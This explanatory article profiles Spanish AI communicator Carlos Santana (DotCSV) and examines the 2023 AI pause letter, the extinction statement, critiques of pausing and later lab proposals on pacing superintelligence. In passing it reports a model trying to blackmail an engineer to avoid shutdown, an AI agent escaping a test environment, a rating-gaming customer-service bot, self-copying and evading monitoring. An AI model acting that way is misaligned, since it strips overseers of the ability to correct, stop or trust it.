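# Carlos Santana Vega (DotCSV) on existential AI risk and the 2023 pause letter

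## Carlos Santana Vega and the two public warnings of 2023

Carlos Santana Vega is a Spanish computer engineer and teacher who explains artificial intelligence (AI) on YouTube under the name DotCSV. Two documents from 2023 are the background to his remarks on catastrophic AI risk. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). In May, the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Several prominent people signed both, but the documents commit signatories to different things, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

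### Santana and his channel

Santana, born in Gran Canaria in 1992, holds degrees in computer engineering and business administration from the University of Las Palmas and a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki. He opened the channel in 2017. Its profile still states his original aim of teaching people about AI so that they understand how "the next industrial revolution" works (quoted in Górriz, 2026, *Con la IA, la tecnología se va a volver mucho más amable*). By October 2026 the channel had more than 900,000 followers.

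The name DotCSV is a pun on .csv, a common extension for data files, and Santana's initials. In 2022 he told Jot Down Kids, a Spanish magazine for young readers, that he had thought of such a channel some years earlier but dropped the idea. He returned to it in the summer of 2017, when he saw public interest in AI growing.

His standing rests on teaching rather than research. DaSCI's podcast notice *AI, Beyond the Hype* (2025) presents him as one of Spain's leading AI communicators. On 12 November 2026 he lectured to more than 300 students and professionals in Murcia, and the University of Murcia's *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (2026) ranks him among the biggest explainers of AI in Spanish. Both organisations were promoting events with him, but the size of his audience supports their descriptions.

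### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. Santana explained the idea to Jot Down Kids in 2022, using the older name "strong AI". He said that a program trained to tell dogs from cats does that job well but can't tell dragons from dinosaurs. A single human brain can learn a language, cook a meal and finish the day's Wordle, and strong AI would be just as versatile.

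The Future of Life Institute sets a higher bar in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where AGI means systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". An AI as good as an ordinary accountant, translator and programmer might count as AGI on the looser definition but would fall well short of the institute's.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess; a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, strategy and persuasion as well. The word appears in the pause letter only in the notes, as the title of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The corresponding phrase in the body is "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

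Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Suppose a company trains a customer-service system to earn high satisfaction ratings, and the system learns to promise refunds that the company does not offer. The ratings go up, but the company did not want false promises, so the system is to that extent misaligned.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its operators can't reach, so that the copies would keep running after the original was switched off. A misaligned system does not always lead to loss of control. The refund-promising system is a nuisance, but the company can take it offline the same afternoon.

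An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity survives it. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Existential catastrophes would include a pandemic that killed everyone or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

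### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, and the pause letter appeared later that month. On 1 May the New York Times published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The broadcaster DW reported his resignation as part of the same wave of alarm that had produced the letter. Also in May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden and Vice-President Harris to discuss regulation, and on 30 May all three signed the extinction statement. If the laboratories had stopped training on 29 March, as the letter's signatories wanted, the six-month pause would still have had four months left when the extinction statement came out.

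### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023 on the Future of Life Institute's page, but the first press reports and at least one prominent signature date from 29 March, which is the relevant date for the public debate. The institute had put the text under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media earlier than planned.

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then only weeks old. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute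 stressed that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale.

The reasons in the letter appear as a series of questions about machines flooding the public with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds replacing people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not occur. Somebody worried mainly about disinformation or employment could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

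The institute's staff wrote the text and consulted AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* listed Musk, Bengio, Russell, Stability AI head Emad Mostaque and researchers at DeepMind among the signatories. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The chief executives whose companies had the most work to stop, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, did not. Reuters also reported, citing the European Union's transparency register, that the institute got most of its money from the Musk Foundation.

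Roughly 85 per cent of the pause letter's signatures date from its first two months. Reuters counted more than 1,000 on 29 March, and Business Insider gave an early figure of 1,125. El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) reported about 3,000 by 4 April, and Carmona's *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?* (2023) reported more than 27,000 by May. The total stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

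The early lists of signatories are somewhat unreliable because pranksters added people who never signed. The institute admitted this, said it had tightened its checks, and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also conceded that not every genuine signatory agreed with all of the text. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but its intention was right.

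### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. It calls for treating the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The center kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each expert would know that the others did and that this was no secret.

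More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when Roose (2023) reported its release in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. A few signatories were from Spain, such as the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia and the psychologist Helena Matute of Deusto University.

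### An action and a ranking

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared the two documents on the day the extinction statement appeared. The statement was short enough to print in full. More important than the difference in length, the pause letter calls for an action, while the extinction statement only ranks a risk. The letter specifies who should act (the laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not), what they should stop, at what threshold and for how long, so an observer could check afterwards whether they had done it. The extinction statement has no addressee, measure or deadline, so no laboratory could breach it.

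This helps explain the difference in signatures. The chief executive of an AI company could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still start a larger training run without contradicting himself. Sánchez (2023), in *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, observed that the March letter had lacked many names from the main laboratories, and asked why the industry's leaders did not simply stop if they really feared the dangers. That is a fair question, but Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had suggested other measures, namely cooperation among the leading developers, more research on language models and an international safety organisation. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also called for new institutions and guardrails. Those were his own proposals, and signing the 22-word statement did not mean endorsing them.

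The gap matters for anyone who comments on the documents from outside, including Santana. Doubting that a six-month pause would help does not mean denying that AI could cause extinction. A person may take that risk seriously and still think a pause is the wrong remedy, or far too small a one.

### Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky

Of the three best-known people who warned of disaster from AI, only Bengio signed both documents. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with a third colleague. Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, dates his signature on the pause letter to 29 March in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). His name is second on the extinction statement.

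Hinton's name comes first there, but *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he had not signed the pause letter. This is poor evidence that he opposed its aim, because the same article reported that he thought companies should not scale up the technology further until they knew whether they could control it. That condition has no time limit, so it could delay a company for much longer than the six months the letter requested.

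Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has worked on the problem of AGI since 2001, publicly declined to sign the pause letter. In "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", published in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that he respected the people who had signed and that a six-month moratorium was better than none. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Two months later he did sign the extinction statement, which proposed no remedy. His name is on an archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, well below those of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

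## What Santana has said about AI risk and the pause

Santana's opinion of the pause letter is unknown. No written statement by him is known on the letter, the extinction statement, or Hinton, Bengio or Yudkowsky. But he publishes mostly video, and his videos and livestreams from the spring of 2023 have not been checked, nor has most of the Spanish press from 2023 to 2025. He may have discussed the letter at length in those sources, so the lack of a known written statement doesn't indicate what he thinks of it.

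The written record begins in May 2022, ten months before the pause letter, and resumes in November 2025. It consists of two interviews in Santana's own words, a notice for a podcast and a university's account of a lecture. In much of it he explains techniques or recounts the field's history without taking a side. He gives opinions less often, and only some concern danger.

### How machines learn

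Jot Down Kids interviewed Santana six months before the release of ChatGPT. He explained that AI covers any machine that performs tasks people associate with intelligence, such as solving problems or making decisions. Machine learning is the branch in which the machine learns from data, so nobody has to program its behaviour in advance.

He also described the mathematics behind training, the activity that the pause letter's signatories later wanted to halt. A derivative measures how one quantity changes when another does. For example, it could give the effect on a pupil's final mark of studying maths for an extra hour a day. Training uses the same kind of calculation to work out how to adjust the system so that its decisions improve, and the computer repeats the adjustment many times.

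His example of a system that learns to paint was the generative adversarial network, which pits two AI programs against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. He compared them to a forger printing banknotes and a police officer looking for fakes. As the officer gets better at spotting forgeries, the forger has to make better ones.

Such programs are usually called neural networks, a name that can lead people to compare them with the brain. Santana accepted that biology had inspired them but denied that they work in the same way as the brain, or even in a similar way. He said that birds also inspired the design of aeroplanes, which fly very differently.

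### Strong AI and consciousness

In 2022 Santana called strong AI, his term for AGI, a much-desired goal that people in the field were working towards. He did not say when they might reach it or whether he thought it was safe. A year later Sánchez described a dispute between sceptics, who thought AI too undeveloped to be an existential threat, and people who expected AGI soon because AI had already overtaken humans in some areas. Santana's remarks fit either position.

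Asked whether people would live to see a conscious machine, Santana said he would answer no, though AI had often surprised him. He thought it "quite improbable". In his view, recent progress had been spectacular and had achieved things people believed impossible, but it was not bringing the field any closer to artificial consciousness. He said that intelligence and consciousness are very different things, and asked how anyone could tell if a machine did become conscious.

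That last question is a problem for his own answer, because if nobody knows how to recognise a conscious machine, it is hard to be sure that the field is not getting closer to one. His argument works better as a warning against inferring that a system has experiences because it writes fluently, and that warning doesn't depend on any forecast.

Santana's doubt about consciousness does not imply doubt about catastrophic risk. A trading program can bankrupt its owner without feeling anything, and a much more capable system could do far greater damage in the same way. Loss of control depends on what a system can do and what it pursues, so someone could agree with Santana's entire answer and still sign the extinction statement.

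### Language and the hidden AI answer

By 2022, Santana was most amazed by machines' mastery of language, which he had not expected in the short term. By his account, programs that could barely string five words together had given way within about a year to models that wrote paragraph after paragraph in several languages, more eloquently than many people.

Santana expected machines to produce text that readers could not tell from a person's. To demonstrate this, he asked readers if they had noticed that an AI wrote the answer to the third question, which was whether people already live surrounded by AI. That answer is therefore not evidence of his own views.

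Santana presented the trick as a playful surprise, and the uses he mentioned were practical, such as telling his video editor in plain words to cut ten seconds from a clip or turn up the volume on a track. A critic of AI could use the same trick to illustrate the danger of machine-made propaganda, one of the worries in the pause letter.

He also expected people to form closer relationships with machines. He seldom watches science fiction about AI because he finds little of it realistic, but he made an exception for the film *Her* and for "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror*. In both, people become emotionally attached to an artificial companion. He said that voice assistants worked rather badly when the scripts were written, and that technology had caught up with the fiction in a very short time. He did not say whether he found the prospect welcome or worrying.

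When asked what quantum computers would do for AI, Santana declined to make a forecast. He said that they still had much to prove and that nobody knew whether they would speed up the algorithms behind AI.

### Bias and ethics

In 2022 he discussed bias at greater length than any other harm. He asked readers to imagine a thoracic surgeon with twenty years' experience who saves a patient's life after a seven-hour operation. The Spanish sentence doesn't specify the surgeon's sex, but he thought most readers would picture a man. AI systems can learn the same habit from data that reflect society. Until fairly recently, he said, Google Translate always made "doctor" masculine and "nurse" feminine, which also helped perpetuate the stereotype. By the time of the interview, it offered both the masculine and feminine forms of "the doctor".

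Santana recommended designing algorithms to be neutral and objective, free of outside influence, and testing how they affect individuals and society. The first recommendation fits poorly with his own explanation, because if a translator learns its bias from the data, even unprejudiced developers will produce a biased translator unless they correct the data or the results. Testing is more useful because it can uncover unintended bias.

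He had no doubt that ethics is fundamental to developing AI. He said that algorithms should respect people's rights and dignity, and that people have to consider the threats of any disruptive technology as well as its opportunities. He quoted the *Spider-Man* line about great power and great responsibility, and argued that this responsibility requires well-defined ethical frameworks that everyone now taking part in AI agrees to work within.

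This is the closest he comes in the interview to a position on governing AI. It overlaps with the Future of Life Institute's request for shared safety rules, but not with its request that laboratories stop training first. The negative consequences he had in mind were also much smaller than those at issue in 2023, since he was referring to what he had just said about bias. The interview was for young readers, and none of the questions concerned extinction or loss of control.

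### The 2025 podcast

Santana next appears in the written record as the guest on DaSCI's *Episode 51* (2025), which the Andalusian data science institute recorded at a regional AI congress and released on 11 November 2025. The institute's notice lists the topics he discussed but doesn't quote him, so readers can't tell from it which side he took.

Two of the topics concerned whether progress would last. One was the possibility of an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after inflated expectations, and what would follow if investors had created a bubble. The other was the difficulty of improving AI on problems without a clear test of success. Developers can train a system to write programs by automatically checking whether the programs pass tests, but they have no comparable check for a good novel or a well-planned software architecture.

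The programme also covered questions closer to social risk, including which human abilities AI would weaken or strengthen and whether people would come to depend on it. Another was whether anyone would still be able to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video), or whether open-source models would make detection futile. Santana's 2022 example of the forger and the police officer illustrates the difficulty, because a good detector can also be used to train a better forger, but it does not show whether he thinks detection is futile.

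The programme included a question about why the EU's AI Act had "become obsolete" with the rise of generative AI, and another about how regulatory uncertainty affects innovation in Europe compared with the United States and China. The first question assumes the law is obsolete, but DaSCI wrote it, and Santana could have agreed or disagreed with that premise. His answer, which can be heard in the recording, would be informative because someone who thinks binding rules go out of date within a few years might also doubt a government moratorium, or might want faster and stricter rules.

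### The 2026 interview

*Carlos Santana* (Górriz, 2026), published on 19 October, is another source in Santana's own words. He was speaking at the live recording of a podcast on 16 September at the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, held for the fifteenth anniversary of the technology company Cuatroochenta. He had been the podcast's first guest about five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

He began by saying that "machine learning" now sounded archaic to him. Like "big data", it had once seemed futuristic but now reminded him of 2016. He then explained machine learning much as he had in 2022, this time using face recognition as his example. Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks, caused the current boom, and people call the boom "AI" because they treat deep learning as if it were the whole field.

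Górriz then asked how well human intelligence was handling artificial intelligence. Santana answered that people are impressive in many ways but quite limited at predicting the future. They adapt well and quickly get used to new things. He thought many people failed to notice how AI was developing and where it was leading. If they extrapolated the progress of previous years to the next few, he said, they would see that the world was going to change enormously.

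Santana's claim that people are poor forecasters is in some tension with his claim that the world will certainly change a great deal, unless the trend indicates only the size of the change. Someone who expects cures for most diseases and someone who expects human extinction can both agree that the world will be very different. Even this limited claim depends on the trend continuing, and the only reason he gives for expecting that is the speed of progress so far.

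Santana's point about adapting is also only partly reassuring. He uses it partly to explain why people overlook what is happening, since they quickly come to see new advances as routine. Adapting also works best when people can make mistakes and correct them afterwards. It helped societies live with cars and the internet, but it would be no use after an extinction. Santana was speaking about AI's progress in general, so his remark is not an argument that people could adapt to any danger AI creates.

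The headline quotes a more hopeful prediction of his, that AI will make technology "much friendlier and more accessible". This is similar to his wish in 2022 to edit videos by talking to the computer. The interview also covers fears about AI, so neither the headline nor his comments on forecasting should be taken as his whole opinion of the risks.

### The Murcia lecture

On 12 November 2026, Santana gave a lecture titled "The future of AI: beyond the hype". According to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*, he asked what AI has in store for people and encouraged the audience to get past their first amazement. He traced AI's development from systems that generate images, video, music and text to a technology present everywhere, and discussed how it would keep advancing and what this would mean for society.

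The university paraphrases him throughout. Its most informative sentence reports that he urged the audience to distinguish the promises of the moment from the technology's true potential, but it does not identify the promises he considered exaggerated. Scepticism about hype does not mean that he considers the risks low, since a person may think that companies oversell this year's products and still expect later systems to be dangerously powerful. His comment to Górriz about an enormously changed world, published less than a month earlier, makes it unlikely that by "beyond the hype" he meant that AI would matter little.

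### From 2022 to 2026

Santana's forecasts became broader over these four years. In 2022 he predicted particular abilities and habits, such as fluent writing, software that obeys spoken requests and emotional attachment to assistants, and spoke of strong AI as an aspiration. By 2026 he was predicting that AI would transform the world within years. His caution about forecasting hardly changed. In 2022 he said AI regularly surprised him, and in 2026 he said people are bad at seeing what is coming.

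The subjects changed too, from how the technology works to investment bubbles, dependence on AI and European law. This may not reflect a change in his own concerns. A magazine for young readers asked him about derivatives and favourite films, while a research institute at a professional congress asked about regulation and funding. AI had also become a much larger part of public life by 2025 and 2026, so any interviewer then would have had different questions.

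## How the pause was meant to work, and the objections to it

The pause letter fits on two pages and leaves out much of the practical detail. The Future of Life Institute supplied some of it within three weeks, in a published Q&A and a brief for policymakers.

In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell explained that the pause was meant to give regulation time to catch up. He said developers had built a powerful technology before anyone had written rules for it, and governments tend to move slowly.

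### Which training runs would stop

The proposed pause covered any system "more powerful than GPT-4", but the letter did not define a measure of power. The Future of Life Institute later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, but gave no figure. It said most researchers accepted total computation as a good proxy for a system's power.

OpenAI had not published how much computation it used for GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) reproduced an outside estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much as the next closest model. If that was right, very few companies were close to the pause's threshold.

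The two measures give different results in some cases. If OpenAI had improved GPT-4 with a modest amount of extra training, the letter would have ruled out the result as more powerful than GPT-4, but a computation threshold might have allowed the extra training. It is also unclear whether the pause applied to releases, because the letter covers only training, whereas Russell spoke of a pause on "development and release". A laboratory that had already finished a stronger model by March 2023 could have released it under the letter's wording but not under Russell's.

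### Who would check

The letter doesn't list the "key actors" who would have to stop, and it doesn't assign anyone to verify that they had. The outside experts it calls for would oversee the new safety rules, not check whether anyone was secretly training a model.

Computation is the obvious thing to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors could measure it through operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to monitor data centres, and it wanted chips to have built-in software that would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Governments would have had to set all of this up first, so a pause that began in the spring of 2023 would have depended largely on trusting the laboratories.

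Later proposals are more specific. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of AI development above a computing threshold and could pause that development if the risks were unacceptable.

### What the laboratories would do in the meantime

The laboratories would write the shared safety rules with independent experts, and the rules had to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is close to the standard of proof in a criminal trial. As a precedent, the letter's notes cite a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A family car passes this much easier test, though nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the car will never hurt anyone. The letter has no rule on who would appoint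 the experts or settle disputes about whether a system met the standard.

Researchers could keep improving existing systems, for example by making them more accurate and easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute also wanted developers to help policymakers speed up regulation "in parallel". The measures it proposed included new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

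### Refusal, and the end of the pause

The letter does not specify which governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause, how soon, or with what penalties. *Policymaking in the Pause* makes seven recommendations, none of which is a moratorium. The closest is a rule that would allow companies large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment.

The end of the pause is just as unclear, because "at least 6 months" sets only a minimum. The institute called it a six-month pause in its answers to questions, but its brief described a pause "until" the laboratories had rules that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt. If the rules had been half written in September 2023, the laboratories could have resumed training under the first version but might have waited years under the second.

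Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, offered an alternative in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* Developers would run specific tests on their models and pause only if a model failed. The pause's length would not be arbitrary, and developers could pause many times as more dangerous systems appeared. Unlike the letter, his scheme specifies what would trigger a pause, but it depends on tests good enough to catch the danger.

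### Objections in Spain

Nuria Oliver, scientific director of the research centre ELLIS Alicante, made the fullest Spanish case against the letter in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, published in El País on 3 May 2023 (Oliver, 2023). She agreed that governing AI was a priority but thought the signatories were worried about the wrong things. She listed harms that were already happening, including the use of personal data without consent, low pay for workers who label training data, discrimination by algorithms and the carbon footprint of large models. She also objected to the power of a few companies and their billionaire owners. She attributed the letter's focus to longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to the far future and, in her view, can justify neglecting people alive today.

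Oliver overstates her case when she says that all these issues are absent from the letter. Its list of worries begins with propaganda and untruth, and its signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The Future of Life Institute replied to similar critics that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. People can also object to a technology that might kill people alive today without accepting longtermism. Oliver's argument about priorities is stronger, because legislators have limited time and the letter contains nothing on privacy or the workers who label data.

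She also thought it impossible to develop a system of governance in six months, when Europe had already spent more than two years on the AI Act. The institute itself expected the work to take longer and hoped the pause would build political will.

José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote *Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for Machines"), shared the signatories' alarm but disagreed with the proposed pause. He told El Mundo that a huge technical advance was reaching a society without the education or laws to deal with it. He called for faster lawmaking and ethical oversight of the technology, and said that stopping scientific development was not a solution.

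The signatories also wanted faster lawmaking, so the dispute is about whether the law can catch up while the technology keeps advancing. Latorre himself warned against losing half a century legislating for something that advances so fast. Russell said in a World Economic Forum podcast that developers do not understand how their systems work, so they find it very hard to stop them from doing anything in particular. A law against dangerous behaviour would not give engineers a way to comply. Russell concluded that a company that can't meet the rules shouldn't release the system. Latorre could accept that condition without a general pause.

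Óscar Cordón, professor of AI at the University of Granada, considered superintelligence too remote to matter yet. He told El Mundo that worrying about it now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also suspected that some of the companies behind the letter were the ones losing the research race.

The comparison with Mars was weak even in 2023. A Martian colony would fill up slowly and visibly, whereas Yudkowsky warned that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. The comparison looks weaker now that the heads of OpenAI are proposing limits on superintelligence. Some signatories were also concerned with more immediate dangers. Ulises Cortés of the National Supercomputing Center in Barcelona, who signed the letter, described to El Mundo the decline of truth and the damage to democracy. He compared the situation to a thousand uncertified cars left around Madrid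 for anyone to drive, with or without a licence. Cordón's suspicion about motives may be correct for some companies, but it would not explain why an academic like Cortés signed.

### Rivals who would not stop

Kurzweil (2023), an inventor and a director of engineering at Google, argued in *A Note From Ray Kurzweil on the Recent Call to Pause Work* that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that refused. He called this a serious coordination problem, and he also feared losing benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. City AM's *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won't stop the race* argued that because investors back the companies at the front, none of them has a reason to stop first. In El Mundo, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubted that a moratorium made sense at all, because people would find ways around it.

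The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control. It suspected that the laboratories wanted to pause but felt unable to do so alone, in which case a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. That could work if each company could see that the others had stopped, so the lack of an inspector is a serious flaw. The argument about catching up also weakens as the pause gets longer. A laboratory might accept losing six months of its lead, but few would accept an open-ended wait for safety rules while a competitor kept training.

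### Yudkowsky's opposite complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the pause was far too short. He argued in TIME that researchers had needed more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half that time. He expected such a system to kill everyone if developers failed to make it safe, so they could not learn from a failed first attempt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power allowed for any AI system and track every sale of graphics processors, the chips used for training. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, and that the allied countries should carry them out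 even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky's plan includes the enforcement that the letter lacks, but it risks war. Someone who puts the danger from AI at a few per cent could reasonably find that risk too great, and Yudkowsky accepted that people could honestly argue that his treaty did not justify the force it might require. He did not expect governments to adopt it. Defenders of the shorter pause could reply that governments unable to agree on a six-month pause are unlikely to agree on a thirty-year one, and that a brief pause might be useful practice.

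### Why a fixed cap would leak

Yudkowsky wanted the cap on computing power to fall over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same machines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, it grows about 2.4-fold (the square root of six) in six months.

Suppose that regulators in March 2023 had capped every training run at 100 units of computation. By September, better methods would have let a 100-unit run match a run of about 240 units using March's methods. To offset this improvement, the regulators would have had to lower the cap to about 41 units by September and about 17 by the following March. A cap on large runs alone would therefore not freeze capability, although a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency does not make a system 2.4 times as capable.

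The calculation assumes that research on algorithms continues at its usual speed during the pause, and it applies a 2025 estimate to 2023. The letter would have allowed such research as long as nobody trained a system more powerful than GPT-4. If researchers need very large runs to discover or confirm their best ideas, the gain would be smaller. A limit on capability itself would close the gap in principle, but a laboratory can't be sure how capable a system will be before training it.

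### What followed

No joint pause took place. On 30 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Russell was less categorical in his podcast interview that year. He mentioned new Chinese rules requiring AI systems to output true information, which some people read as a ban on language models. He also mentioned Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. Neither was the public, verifiable halt by all key actors that the letter Russell signed had called for. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's director, complained in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that AI companies would not say when or even how they might slow down.

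In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. This time the institute included conditions for ending the halt, but not a way to decide when the consensus is broad enough.

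The heads of the laboratories began calling for restraint themselves in 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had urged the industry to improve its models more slowly without stopping training, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. Trent thought the idea would protect the companies already in the lead. In the same month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Critics of the 2023 letter had predicted this for anyone who stopped alone.

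On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and the 2023 pause letter had left much the same questions open.

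They did suggest measuring how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, using a metric called perplexity or pretraining loss. Lower values are better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

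The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the objections in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. A company could also adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on only the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

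He proposed that laboratories also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The choice of measure would change which models have to wait. A limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, even though o3 scores higher (149 to 137).

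## Why Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky expect danger

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky all think that people could lose control of AI and die as a result, but for different reasons. Hinton starts from how digital systems learn, Bengio from the danger of building systems that pursue goals, and Yudkowsky from how little control training gives developers over those goals. An objection that weakens one argument may therefore not affect another.

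### Hinton: machines that pool what they learn

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) is the transcript of an interview that Hinton gave to the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 9 July 2025. His argument there runs as follows:

1. Identical copies of a digital system can learn from different data and share the results directly, which people can't do.
2. Digital systems may therefore become more intelligent than people.
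3. Systems that act on their own set themselves subgoals, and gaining power and staying in operation help with almost any goal.
4. People could not restrain more intelligent systems with those subgoals, and the systems might not need people.

Conclusion: AI could wipe out humanity.

The sharing works because a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A thousand copies of one network can each train on different material, then average their adjustments so that every copy gets the combined result. Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits. By those figures, one exchange between copies carries as much information as at least ten billion sentences. The practical gap is smaller, since many of the bits are tiny corrections, but people can't merge their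 memories at all.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about subgoals, because pooled learning might explain why people would lose a contest with AI but not why there would be one. Hinton illustrated subgoals with a trip from Switzerland to North America, which requires getting to an airport first. In the same way, he expects an AI agent to work out that more power would help it finish its task, and that it can't finish if somebody turns it off.

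As evidence he cited a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to shut it down, although nobody had trained it to do so. Bengio has said that researchers saw the same behaviour in experiments. These experiments show that a model can respond to a threat of shutdown with blackmail, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

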